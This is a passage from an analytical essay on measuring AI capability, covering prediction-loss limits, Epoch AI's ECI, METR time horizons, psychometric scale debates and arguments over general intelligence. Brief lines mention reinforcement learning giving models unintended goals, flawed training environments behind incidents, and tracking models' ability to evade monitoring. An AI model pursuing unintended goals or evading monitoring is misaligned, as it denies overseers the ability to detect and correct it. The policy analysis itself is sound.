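| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o on the index, although their losses are almost identical. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 is more awkward for Pachocki because it scores 12 points lower than o3 even though its loss is 0.026 lower, a difference equal to more than a year's progress at the pre-2026 rate. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3.

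These examples are strong evidence against using loss alone to rank finished models. They are weaker evidence against Pachocki's claim that surprising new abilities come mainly from compression, because reinforcement learning may need a good predictor to build on. Larsen and colleagues think it is unclear how much further reinforcement learning can go without better pretraining.

Kaplan's second drawback is that developers can raise their loss on purpose. A developer trying to stay outside a limit on loss could easily make its model predict worse without making it less useful. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a model that never produces the letter Z. Its loss is infinite on any text that contains one, but it could still be extremely capable. A less obvious version would give tokens containing a Z a millionth of their proper probability. If one token in a hundred contains a Z, this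 raises the loss by about 0.14 nats, which would hide nearly a year of progress at the recent rate.

An auditor could catch such a crude trick by reading the training code and data. Larsen and colleagues worry more about changes with an innocent explanation, such as training a model to predict several tokens at once. Davidmanheim accepts that deliberate sabotage would be easy, but thinks the loss of a pretrained model is harder to game than most alternatives.

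Honest measurements from different companies aren't directly comparable either. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers the loss per token. If two models each have a total loss of 1,200 nats on the same passage, but one splits it into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,600, their losses per token are 0.92 and 0.75. Dividing by the number of characters instead removes this difference, so losses would be easy to compare if developers also agreed on a test text. For now, each company runs its own code on its own data, and Kaplan thinks outsiders can compare only the slopes of the two published curves.

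The third drawback is that if a limit applies only to pretraining, companies will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to give models goals their developers didn't intend. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), Anthropic has thousands of training environments for this stage and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would therefore track not only loss but also the overall capability of finished models, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

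Larsen and colleagues agree with much of this criticism but still support a limit on loss, because it would slow development somewhat and could be the start of a broader standard. A crude measure may be good enough for that purpose, but not for showing how far a finished model is from the best possible one.

### How fast models improve at a fixed loss

Kaplan's examples don't show how much of recent progress a limit on loss would leave untouched. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated this for open-weight models, whose developers let anyone download and run them. He took 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, ranging from 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. For each he measured the loss of the underlying pretrained model on text from after all the models' training data ended, adjusted for differences in tokens. He then fitted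 a straight-line formula:

$$\text{ECI} = a + b \cdot \text{loss} + c \cdot \text{release date}$$

The coefficient $c$ is the number of ECI points that models gain per year when loss stays the same. Its estimated value is 6.9, with a 95% interval from 4.8 to 9.0. The best open-weight models as a group gained 13.3 points a year over the same period, so $c$ is 52% of their rate of gain, with an interval from 35% to 75%.

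The formula explained 90% of the variation in ECI scores. If the result holds for the leading closed models, which Ivanov considers far from certain, holding loss constant would at most halve the speed of progress. Over two years, the best open-weight models would gain about 14 points instead of 27.

Newer models usually have lower losses too, so the two trends are hard to separate with only nineteen models. The release date also reflects everything else that changed over those 18 months, including any training aimed at the benchmarks in the ECI, which could make the estimate too high. But companies under a limit would move money and researchers from pretraining to other methods, so progress at a fixed loss could be faster than it was in Ivanov's sample.

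The philosopher Toby Ord has a different worry, that the sudden steepening of OpenAI's curve could come from how the company measured it. OpenAI tests on code, and recent models were trained with more emphasis on code, so they may have improved faster on the test than at prediction in general. Mowshowitz doubts that the measurement explains the curve's shape but thinks it possible, and notes that OpenAI admits the test set is small.

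Ivanov checked whether his estimate depended on the type of text. He measured loss on web text, code and a miscellaneous collection. The three losses rose and fell closely together from model to model, and his estimate of 52% barely changed. This is some reassurance about using code as the test text, but not about the bend in OpenAI's curve, because Ivanov used other companies' models and fitted a single straight line over the whole period. OpenAI could settle much of the question by publishing the same 13 models' losses on ordinary prose.

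A change in how OpenAI splits text into tokens can't explain the bend either, because it came with GPT-4o in 2024 and the steep fall began in February 2026. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the curve may not correct for this change. A small test set is also less of a problem for the trend than for the level. All 13 models predict the same code, so an unusually easy sample would lower all their losses together, and the effect would mostly cancel out in comparisons between them.

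### An ideal predictor would still make mistakes

The main obstacle to using loss as a measure of distance from optimal capability is that a model can predict data perfectly without being good at the task the data records. Better measurements would not change this. For example, a model with a divergence of zero on records of amateur chess games would give blunders a total probability of 30% in a position where amateurs blunder 30% of the time. If it played by drawing moves from its own predictions, it would lose as often as the amateurs do. A perfect chess player would predict the same games badly, because it would keep expecting the best move.

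A good reply is that text contains much more than people's mistakes. Predicting the results section of a scientific paper from its methods section requires knowledge of how the experiment turned out, which the researchers didn't have when they started. An ideal predictor of all human writing would need more knowledge than any person has, and reinforcement learning might turn that knowledge into excellent chess or science. This fits well with Pachocki's picture of developers harnessing a predictor's intelligence.

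But the reply makes capability depend on both what the predictor has learned and how well later training puts it to use, and loss measures only the first. Two systems built on the same ideal predictor would both have a divergence of zero, yet their capabilities could differ as much as those of GPT-4o and o3.

For the text that OpenAI uses, the optimal model predicts the company's code as well as possible. If it were given a file to continue, it would write what OpenAI's programmers would probably have written, including their bugs and slow algorithms. A programmer could still make that code faster and more reliable, but this wouldn't reduce the model's divergence, which would already be zero.

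## Whether equal steps on a capability scale are equal

Prediction loss has a real unit, but it measures prediction. Epoch AI designed the ECI to measure capability, so it matters more whether ECI points are real units. Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, meaning that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. If that is right, an ECI point is like a degree Celsius, and the distance between two models has a definite size even though the scale has no upper limit.

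When Ho and colleagues extended their data back to GPT-3, the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was about 0.6 units and the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was about 1.0, yet many people found the earlier step more impressive. Ho and colleagues suggest that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the later step less noticeable, or that sparse data distorted the older scores. Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, offers the simpler explanation that the step sizes come from the statistical model's assumptions, so there was never much reason to expect them to match anyone's impressions.

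The title refers to the vertical axis of a progress chart. Claims such as "this model was a big leap" or "progress is slowing down" require an axis on which every unit represents the same amount of capability. Lewis argues that AI has no such axis.

### How the curve determines the distances

IQ scores are a simple example of this problem. Traditional tests rank people by their total scores and then assign IQs so that they form a bell curve with an average of 100. The steps from 85 to 100 and from 130 to 145 are equal because testers construct the scale that way, not because anyone has measured equal differences in intelligence.

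The ECI uses benchmark scores instead of ranks, but its link function plays the same role as the bell curve. The table shows the size of three improvements on one benchmark under two link functions, with the first improvement as the unit.

| Improvement in score | Size with the logistic curve | Size with a straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 50% to 73% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 73% to 88% | 1.0 | 0.65 |
| 88% to 99% | 2.6 | 0.48 |

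The last improvement is the largest with the logistic curve and the smallest with the straight line, even though the scores and the order of the models are the same. This is what Jo and Wilson mean when they say that ability in IRT is defined by the assumed statistical model and is not the accuracy that an evaluator observes.

Results from other benchmarks can help choose between link functions, but only if all the benchmarks have curves of the same shape. Epoch AI assumes they do. Benchmarks in the ECI can differ in difficulty and slope, but on every benchmark a rise from 27% to 50% takes the same increase in capability as a rise from 73% to 88%. Lewis finds this assumption dubious in principle, and points out that real benchmarks follow the S-curve only approximately.

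Suppose we drop the assumption and let each benchmark $b$ have its own curve $F_b$, which only has to rise with capability:

$$\text{score}(m,b) = F_b(C_m)$$

Any order-preserving function $g$, such as squaring positive numbers, can be applied to every capability $C_m$ without changing the predicted scores, as long as each curve $F_b$ is replaced with one that first undoes $g$ and then applies $F_b$. Benchmark data therefore cannot show whether the original or the transformed scale is right. Psychometricians use models with free curves like these, such as Mokken scaling, but they get only an order from them.

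An exact distance from the optimum requires a scale on which equal steps represent equal differences in capability. Suppose a weak model has a capability of 1, a strong model has 3 and the best possible system has 4. The strong model is then two-thirds of the way from the weak model to the optimum. If we square the numbers, they become 1, 9 and 16, and the strong model is 53% of the way. If we use them as powers of ten, they become 10, 1,000 and 10,000, and it is only 10% of the way. The strong model is nearer to the optimum in all three versions, but the benchmark scores don't determine how much nearer.

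### Michell's challenge to psychometrics

Psychologists debated whether equal steps on a scale are equal long before anyone tested a language model. Lewis traces the debate to Joel Michell, who objected that psychometricians build the assumption that mental traits are quantities into their models. With length, one can test the assumption by laying two one-metre rods end to end and checking that they match a two-metre rod. Nobody can combine two people's algebra skills in this way. A model's good fit to exam results can't replace such a test, because the model fits equally well if the scale is stretched unevenly and the curves are adjusted to match.

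Michell also noticed that an IRT scale would lose its units if its questions became perfectly precise, which seems suspicious. Suppose everyone above a certain ability always gets a question right and everyone below it always gets it wrong. With ten such questions of increasing difficulty, someone who passes seven is more able than someone who passes six, but the results don't show how far apart they are. In IRT, information about distance comes from people near a question's difficulty sometimes passing and sometimes failing.

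One possible answer is that a smooth curve gives more information than a sharp threshold, because it connects each level of ability to a different chance of success, while a threshold only separates people into two groups. But as Lewis notes, this works only if the inconsistency depends on ability. If it comes from ambiguous wording or tired students, the distances partly measure the faults of the test.

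Schools have the same difficulty when they try to follow children's progress over many years. A seven-year-old and a sixteen-year-old can't usefully take the same exam, so test designers link a series of increasingly hard exams, much as Epoch AI links benchmarks. The linking method can make children's progress seem to speed up or stall, and there is little evidence about which method is right. Epoch AI also has far less data than school test designers, who may have hundreds of questions, each answered by thousands of people.

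### Time horizons as a second test

METR's time horizons seem to avoid the problem because their unit is the minute. METR asks skilled people to do a set of mostly software tasks and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to a model and fits a curve to its successes and failures. In Lewis's notation, the curve is

$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\bigl(\alpha(\log h - \log t)\bigr)$$

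where $t$ is the time people need for the task, $h$ is the model's time horizon and $\alpha$ says how quickly the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. On a task whose length equals the horizon, the two logarithms cancel and the model has a 50% chance. Suppose a model has a horizon of 60 minutes and an $\alpha$ of 0.6, with logarithms to base 2. It completes 65% of half-hour tasks, 35% of two-hour tasks and 23% of four-hour tasks. Its horizon at an 80% success rate is only about 12 minutes.

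This is nearly the same equation as the ECI's, with $\log h$ as the capability and $\log t$ as the difficulty. The main difference is that METR measures difficulty by timing people on the tasks, while Epoch AI has to infer it from the models' scores.

METR gives every model the full set of tasks, so the percentage completed contains almost all the information in the model's success curve. If the tasks were spread evenly over 16 doublings in length, from one second to about 18 hours, each doubling of a model's horizon would shift its whole success curve by one doubling. The model would then complete about another sixteenth of the tasks, or roughly 6 percentage points more. Lewis finds about the same rate in METR's results. At that rate, if a model's score rises by 12 points a year, its horizon quadruples every year. The same successes and failures can therefore look like steady progress when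 measured by score and explosive progress when measured by horizon.

Whether equal steps in a model's time horizon are equal steps in capability depends on what a doubling in task length means. Lewis thinks that the time people need grows exponentially as a task gets harder for them. An adult who knows the times tables can answer in a second a question that a child has to work out, and someone with little training might need weeks for an exam question that a doctoral student in mathematics can answer quickly. Most of us wouldn't say that the student is thousands of times better at maths. Psychologists who study response times often use a similar model, in which a fixed difference in ability changes the time someone takes by a fixed factor. If that is right, each doubling in task length adds the same amount of difficulty, and each doubling of a model's horizon is the same improvement in ability.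 Exponential growth in horizons would then mean linear growth in ability.

The length of a task also depends on who does it. METR's own engineers were about ten times as fast as its outside testers on tasks taken from METR's code. If METR had timed people who were twice as fast on everything, every horizon would be half as long. Horizons would still double at the same rate, but a two-hour horizon would correspond to tasks now counted as four hours long.

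Measuring capability in minutes gives strange results. Claude Opus 4.5 has a horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, has one of 719 minutes. This 426-minute step would be a larger advance than everything from the invention of the computer to Opus 4.5. On a logarithmic scale, the same step is 1.3 doublings, compared with 8.2 doublings from a one-minute horizon to Opus 4.5.

Lewis admits that this example may be unfair. Opus 4.6 was somewhat above the trend, estimates for such long tasks are very uncertain, and at an 80% success rate the step is only about 40% as large as all earlier progress. But any quantity that keeps doubling will produce examples like this, because each doubling adds as much as all the previous growth. The step from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5 was also larger than all earlier progress, at both success rates.

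The distance to a goal depends just as much on the choice of scale. Some forecasters treat a horizon of one working month, about 10,000 minutes, as an important threshold. Measured in minutes, Opus 4.6 has covered 7% of the distance from zero to that threshold. On a logarithmic scale that starts at one minute, it has covered 71%. The horizon is a well-defined length of time, and 719 minutes is about two and a half times as long as 293, but problems arise when someone treats the horizon as an amount of capability.

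### Did progress speed up in 2024?

The ECI and the time horizon both seem to have started rising faster in 2024. Epoch AI analyzed models released between December 2021 and December 2025 and found that the best ECI score rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and about 15 points a year after that. It also found that time horizons began rising 40% faster in October 2024. The exact sizes and dates of these changes are uncertain. When Epoch AI repeated the ECI analysis on random resamples of the data, the middle 90% of the estimated speed-ups ran from 1.3 to 3.1 times, and the estimated date of the change ranged from March 2023 to August 2024.

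Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested eight kinds of trend on four measures, judging each trend by how well it predicted later results. Three of the measures showed strong evidence of acceleration: the ECI, the logarithm of the time horizon and an index of maths benchmarks. The best trend for all three was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. The results held when Epoch AI filled in the days between releases so that a burst of small releases would not look like a burst of progress.

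The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Epoch AI thinks this could be because WeirdML gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers haven't focused on those conditions in recent training. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change. The three measures that showed acceleration mostly cover maths and programming, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning works well. Epoch AI therefore believes that the acceleration is real but may not extend to other kinds of work.

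Lewis suspects that the tests changed as well as the models. Many new benchmarks appeared in 2024, and most of them tested maths, coding and multi-step reasoning, which reasoning models are particularly good at. Suppose models had always improved by 1 unit a year in language and 3 units a year in reasoning. With benchmarks that test the two equally, measured overall capability would rise by 2 units a year. If evaluators then switched to benchmarks that were nine-tenths reasoning, the measured rise would be 2.8 units a year, although neither ability was improving any faster. Takayama and Shimizu list a related condition that IRT can't guarantee by itself: questions must work the same way for different groups of test-takers. Reasoning models and older models may be different groups in this sense.

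A similar change could have happened inside METR's test. The shortest quarter of its tasks are mostly single software actions, while most of the longer ones need many actions in a row. Long tasks can separate models much more sharply. If a model's success rate on a single action rises from 95% to 99%, its success rate on a task that needs 20 actions rises from 36% to 82%. A model that improved at a constant rate would therefore climb slowly through the short tasks and quickly through the long ones.

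The evidence for this explanation is suggestive. Benchmarks released since the start of 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep on average as older ones, or about twice as steep without the penalty that Epoch AI's original method put on extreme values. METR's scores start to rise faster at around 25%, which is where the short tasks run out. Lewis also describes a strange result from METR's data, in which changing all of Opus 4.6's failures on short tasks to passes lowers its horizon by about 25%. The better record on short tasks makes the fitted curve steeper, so it crosses 50% at a shorter task length. This would make sense if the short tasks and the longer ones need different slopes and METR's equation fits a single slope to both.

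WeirdML fits this explanation too, since it is a single benchmark with a low slope and its tasks didn't change in 2024. Lewis and Epoch AI therefore both have a reason to expect its lack of acceleration, so that result doesn't favor either of them. The pattern in the slopes also holds only on average. ARC-AGI dates from 2019 but has a much steeper slope than WeirdML, which came out in 2025.

Lewis calls the case "far from conclusive". Newer benchmarks could be sharper and the ECI could correctly adjust for that, as Epoch AI's equation is supposed to do. Or the slopes of older benchmarks could look low because most of the tested models are recent and score near the maximum. At most, Lewis has shown that the agreement between the ECI and time horizons is weaker support for an acceleration than it seems, because both could have the same flaw. The random subsets of benchmarks that Ho and colleagues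 tried don't rule out such a flaw, since each subset usually contains a similar mix of old and new benchmarks. A better test would give older and newer models one varied set of tasks that is neither too easy nor too hard for any of them.

If the scale shows only the order of models, the dispute over acceleration can't be settled in its present form. Stretching the lower part of the ECI so that 8 old points became 15 would make the acceleration disappear. But it wouldn't change the dates on which models reached a given level. According to a later analysis by Epoch AI, the reasoning model o1-mini scored 136.6 in September 2024, and no leading non-reasoning model matched it until GPT-4.5 scored 137.6 more than five months later. The two scores are close enough that their order could be wrong, but if it is right, reasoning models were more than five months ahead however the scale is stretched.

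### Replies to the sceptics

The choice of link function makes less difference in practice than the theory suggests. The logistic curve and the straight line fit Ho and colleagues' data about equally well, and Lewis accepts that the broad picture of progress would be much the same with either. Even replacing each model's ECI with its rank would change a chart of progress little, because the two have a correlation of about 0.97. Rank would still be a bad scale, since a company could seem to speed up progress by releasing 100 small upgrades instead of one large one.

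This reply works for broad comparisons, such as the claim that the best models of 2026 are far ahead of GPT-4. It doesn't work for small gaps between neighbouring models or for scores near 100%, where the two curves give completely different results. More data might show which curve fits better. Chess organisations switched their ratings from a normal curve to a logistic one because weaker players won more often than the normal curve predicted. Similar evidence for AI would have to come from scores close to 0% or 100%, which are currently too noisy.

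A stronger reply is that a Rasch scale has a real unit, because an extra unit of ability has the same effect on the odds of success on every question. Chess ratings work the same way. A player rated 100 points above an opponent should score about 64%, whether the opponent is a beginner or a grandmaster. The ECI doesn't have this property, because its slopes differ between benchmarks. Ten extra ECI points multiply a model's odds by 2.2 on WeirdML and by 8.2 on ARC-AGI.

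Evaluators could try to build a set of benchmarks with equal slopes. Lewis thinks they would have "the right ruler for the wrong thing", because it would measure success at answering questions rather than the ability the questions are supposed to test. The best chess programs never lose to people, so their odds of avoiding defeat are practically infinite, but few people would call them infinitely better at chess. Part of their advantage is that they never make an obvious mistake.

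Psychometricians also disagree about whether the Rasch unit is the right one. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) summarises both sides. Some think it is meaningful to say that one student's odds, or log-odds, of a correct answer are twice another's. Others, following Frederic Lord, reply that any order-preserving change to the scores gives an equally valid model. For example, three students with log-odds of 0, 1 and 2 are equally spaced in log-odds, but their odds are 1, 2.7 and 7.4, so the second gap in odds is 2.7 times the first. A Rasch scale defines how an extra unit changes someone's chances of a correct answer, but it can't show whether ability grows with the odds or with their logarithm.

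Another way to give the scale meaning is to tie it to something outside the test. *BRIDGE* (2026) links an IRT scale to the time people need to complete tasks, so that a model's position on the scale corresponds to a task length. Task lengths are much easier to understand than arbitrary units, but using them doesn't settle whether to measure steps in minutes or in the logarithm of minutes. The step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 looked enormous in minutes but modest on the logarithmic scale.

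The most hopeful reply comes from the history of temperature. Mercury and alcohol expand slightly differently as they warm, so thermometers using them can agree at two fixed points and disagree in between. Nobody could discover the true temperature just by comparing thermometers. Lewis cites the historian and philosopher of science Hasok Chang, whose *Inventing Temperature* describes how scientists gradually improved their instruments and theories together until they had a scale that didn't depend on any particular liquid.

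Thermodynamics provided a reason to prefer the kelvin scale. The greatest possible efficiency of a heat engine depends only on the ratio of two absolute temperatures. An engine working between 600 and 300 kelvins can turn at most half of its heat into work, and the same is true between 800 and 400. On an unevenly stretched scale, the law would be more complicated. A capability scale would need a similar law that relates it simply to something people can measure independently.

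Lewis sees some reasons to think that AI researchers could find a true scale. Models don't get tired, evaluators can reset them or disable parts of them, and prediction loss falls in a regular way as models grow. But early thermometers disagreed only slightly, while the ECI rises in a nearly straight line and time horizons rise exponentially. AI also has few fixed points like the freezing and boiling of water. The history of temperature shows that a field can start without a true scale and later find one, but not that every field will.

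In the meantime, Lewis recommends talking less about capability in general and asking more specific questions. Someone who wants to know whether AI is a serious cybersecurity threat can look at the number of attacks, the price of insurance and the results of hacking tests, each in its own units. People can also compare some gaps without any units. For example, the United States and North Korea clearly differ more in how democratic they are than Iceland and the United States do.

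A few comparisons between steps in AI capability hold on every scale that keeps the models in order. For example, the step from GPT-3 to GPT-5 is larger than the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 because it includes that step. But the relative size of the steps from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and from GPT-4 to GPT-5 depends on the scale. The second is about 1.6 times as large as the first on Ho and colleagues' scale, and about 30 times as large when measured by time horizon in minutes.

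## Whether AI systems have one general ability or several

Stretching a capability scale changes the size of the steps between models but not their order. Choosing different tasks can change the order too, unless the models differ in only one ability. In that case, a more able model should do at least as well as a less able one on every task, and different sets of tasks should give about the same estimate of ability once the evaluator has adjusted for difficulty. But if the models differ in two abilities, such as language and planning, a model that is better at language and worse at planning than another will score higher on a test of mostly language questions and lower on a test of mostly planning problems. Each test then gives its own distance from the optimum, and nothing about the models determines which one is the overall distance.

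### What g describes

Psychologists have argued over the same question about people since 1904, when Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. He proposed that a single factor, *g* for general intelligence, explains the correlations. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) summarises the later evidence. One factor typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation in people's scores. Estimates of *g* from different sets of tests correlate above 0.95, and *g* predicts success at school and at work.

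Psychologists agree much less about what g is. Some think it is a real property of the brain, such as processing speed. Others accept the statistics but deny that any single capacity causes them. Godfrey Thomson proposed an early version of this view, in which tests draw on overlapping samples of many small skills.

Suppose people have nine small skills, which vary independently from person to person. Test A draws equally on skills 1 to 6, test B on skills 4 to 9, and test C on skills 1 to 3 and 7 to 9. Any two tests share three of their six skills, so their scores have a correlation of 0.5. When $K$ tests all have the same positive correlation $r$ with one another, the largest factor accounts for this share of the variation:

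$$\frac{1+(K-1)\,r}{K}$$

With three tests and a correlation of 0.5, the share is two-thirds. That is more than g usually accounts for, although nobody in the example has a general ability. The share also depends on the number of tests, so shares from studies with different numbers of tests aren't directly comparable. Even unrelated tests would give a share of one-third if there were three of them, and one-tenth if there were ten.

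The factor also depends on which systems take the tests. A program might have two separate parts, one for arithmetic and one for translation. If its developers improved both parts with each release, four successive versions might score 20, 40, 60 and 80 on both tests. The correlation would be perfect, and a single factor would explain all the variation. If the developers instead divided a fixed budget between the parts in four different ways, the versions might score 20 and 80, 40 and 60, 60 and 40, and 80 and 20. The correlation would then be −1, even though the program has the same two separate parts in both cases. If all four versions were identical, there would be no variation and therefore no factor, however capable the program was.

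### One factor in language models' scores

Language models' scores have a general factor that looks stronger than the human one. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, analysed 591 models on 12 benchmarks and found a general factor that accounts for about 66% of the variation in benchmark scores. They also estimated that this factor accounts for 94% of the variation in an overall score, compared with a little under 90% in people. They suspect that the models' factor is somewhat inflated, because the benchmarks were more alike than the tests psychologists give to people. Models also don't get tired or lose concentration, which makes their scores more consistent.

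*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) similarly finds that one factor accounts for 75% of the variation across 156 models on 10 widely used benchmarks. It treats this partly as a criticism of the benchmarks, many of which seem to measure the same thing.

A simpler explanation for the correlations is that newer models are better at everything. Krakauer tested this with 19 models that had scores on the same five benchmarks. One factor accounted for 90% of the variation in the scores. He then fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and kept only how far each model was above or below the line. The factor still accounted for 77%. Models that are unusually good at maths for their release date therefore tend to be unusually good at programming and general knowledge too. However, model size could also improve scores on every benchmark,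 and two models released in the same month can differ enormously in size.

Krakauer also looked at what remained after removing the general factor. Scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, were still positively correlated with scores on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and so were scores on school maths and programming. Most other pairs became negatively correlated, with an average of −0.24 over all ten pairs, and Krakauer interprets this as specialised abilities that the general factor had hidden. But the negative average is mostly a result of how the factor is removed. The five benchmarks have nearly equal weights in the factor, so removing it leaves each model with five remainders that must add up to about zero. Five equally variable quantities that add up to zero always have an average correlation of −0.25. The two pairs that stayed positively correlated are better evidence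 of narrower abilities.

In Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations*, the typical pair of benchmarks has a rank correlation of 0.73, and pairs from different fields agree nearly as well as pairs from the same field. But correlations also depend on the range of models in the sample. METR's results, for example, run from a 2019 version of GPT-2 to Claude Opus 4.5, and almost any test would put models that far apart in the same order.

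Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) looks for a second dimension in benchmark scores. It covers benchmarks from 2023 onwards and models with at least eight scores, and fills in missing scores from the five most similar models. It uses principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that varies most between models, then the one that captures most of the remaining variation, and so on. The first component accounts for about half the variation, and its main weights are all positive and fairly even, as expected of a general ability.

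The second component is only slightly larger than expected from random data. A model's value on it rises with success on tests where the model works as an agent, for example by operating a computer, and falls with success on video and very hard maths. Epoch AI named the component "Claudiness" because the five models with the highest values were all versions of Claude and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI.

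Epoch AI describes two worlds that could produce such scores. In the "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, and developers can only raise that ability or fail to. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and developers have to work on each one, which they do because customers want them all. Benchmark scores look much the same in both worlds, as they did for the program with two separate parts.

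Claudiness is weak evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic had concentrated on programming agents, and its models at the time were not also exceptional at advanced maths. Epoch AI gives more weight to the large sums developers spend on specialised training data. If one ability determined performance on every task, developers would have less reason to buy separate data for each industry. But training on those data might also improve performance elsewhere.

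### Where the single factor splits

A much larger dataset shows how easily a dominant factor can disappear. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed 4,395 models on 19 tasks from Big-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning problems that range from tracking shuffled objects to detecting sarcasm. Kearns fitted one factor model to the raw scores and another to scores on a logistic scale, after correcting for lucky guesses. A third also accounted for each language model's size. The table shows each of the largest factors' share of the variation that all the factors explain together.

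| Factor model | Largest | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | 72% | 16% | |
| Logistic scale | 41% | 37% | 14% |
| Logistic scale, with model size | 41% | 36% | 14% |

Kearns concludes that the dominant factor in the raw scores was a stand-in for size. Size does matter, since allowing for it reduces the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48. But the table doesn't support Kearns's conclusion, because the factor split when Kearns changed the scale, and allowing for size afterwards made almost no difference. The choice of scale therefore affects how many abilities models seem to have, as well as how far apart they seem to be.

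The logistic version fits the data better, which is some reason to prefer it, but it doesn't rule out a general ability. It allows its factors to correlate, and the three largest factors all rise with system size, so a more general ability could underlie them.

A good test of the extra factors is whether they help predict results on a new task. Kearns hid one task at a time, estimated the models' abilities from the other 18, and used them to predict the highest scores on the hidden task. The factor model with size had a lower average error than a method based on principal components, 1.16 against 1.47, and did better on 12 of the 19 tasks. A difference of that size could easily be due to chance. The sample is also less informative than its size suggests, because Kearns kept every model with complete results. Ilić and Gignac had cut an earlier version of the same leaderboard from 3,862 models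 to 591 to remove redundant ones.

The evidence for separate abilities is stronger within the single field of planning. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, gave 1,040 planning problems to 11 open-weight models. Some problems are about the next step, such as whether a truck can drive to a certain depot now and what would change if it did. Others are about whether any sequence of moves could produce a given situation, or what must happen on the way to a goal.

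Huang and colleagues compared several versions of item response theory. In one, strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another, because the model adds the two abilities together. In another version, a problem requires both, so the chances multiply:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \sigma(\theta_1 - b_1)\,\times\,\sigma(\theta_2 - b_2)$$

Here $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are a model's two abilities, and $b_1$ and $b_2$ are how much the problem demands of each. Jo and Wilson give the example of 3 + 4 − 1, which takes both addition and subtraction. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of meeting the first demand and a 10% chance of meeting the second, so it solves 6% of such problems. Raising the first chance to 95% brings the success rate to 9.5%, while raising the second by the same 35 points brings it to 27%.

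The multiplying version predicted unseen answers best among the models with one or two abilities, with an error of 0.325, compared with 0.357 for a single ability and 0.353 for two abilities that can make up for each other. Models with three or four abilities did only slightly better. Larger AI models and longer reasoning improved the first ability, which concerns single steps, but barely changed the second, which concerns everything that could eventually happen.

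Huang and colleagues then tried to change the second ability directly. When they gave one model a complete list of the situations it could reach, its accuracy on questions about reachability rose from 57% to 70%. When the model had to write a program to produce the list itself, its accuracy fell to 35%. The complete list raised the model's estimated second ability without changing the first. This is better evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed only one thing. But the largest models in the study had 27 billion parameters, so the second ability may not have stayed flat in today's much larger leading systems.

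### The dispute over general intelligence

Some researchers doubt that general intelligence exists, in machines or in people. In December 2025 Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". He argued that human intelligence is specialised, as quoted in The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*: "We think of ourselves as being general, but it's simply an illusion." His example is chess, which people play badly by the standards of machines because they can't remember enough positions to search many moves ahead.

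Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". He accepts that any finite system must specialise somewhat in what it learns. But he argues that the architecture of a general system is in theory "capable of learning anything computable given enough time and memory", and he thinks brains and today's large AI models come close to this. He finds it more remarkable that people invented chess than that they play it imperfectly.

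LeCun replied at length in a paper with Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They argue that people aren't general even in Hassabis's sense, because limited time, memory and attention let them handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. In the paper's view, people feel general because they don't notice the problems they can't handle.

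There are $2^{1{,}048{,}576}$ rules that give a yes or no answer for every combination of 20 yes-or-no inputs, because each rule has to settle 1,048,576 cases. A system with a million bits of memory can represent only a tiny fraction of them, at most one in $2^{48{,}576}$. But almost all of these rules have no pattern and nobody needs to learn them, so a system loses little of value by specialising in problems that have some pattern. Counting all the rules treats every problem as equally important. The no-free-lunch theorems, which Goldfeder and colleagues cite in support, make the same assumption.

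Neither position gives a single distance from optimal capability. Hassabis is describing what a system could learn with enough resources, whereas an optimum depends on stated limits. Two machines might both be able to learn anything, but one might need an hour for a task that takes the other a million years. Even if LeCun is right that people are specialists, one factor might still summarise performance on the tasks they care about. Goldfeder and colleagues would rather measure how quickly a system learns new tasks and how many it can learn, but someone still has to decide which tasks are important enough to include.

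A more practical approach is to measure progress towards a human standard. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) defines artificial general intelligence as AI whose mental skills are at least as broad and strong as a well-educated adult's. Its test covers ten broad abilities from a widely used theory of human intelligence, each worth up to 10 points out of 100.

| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
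|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
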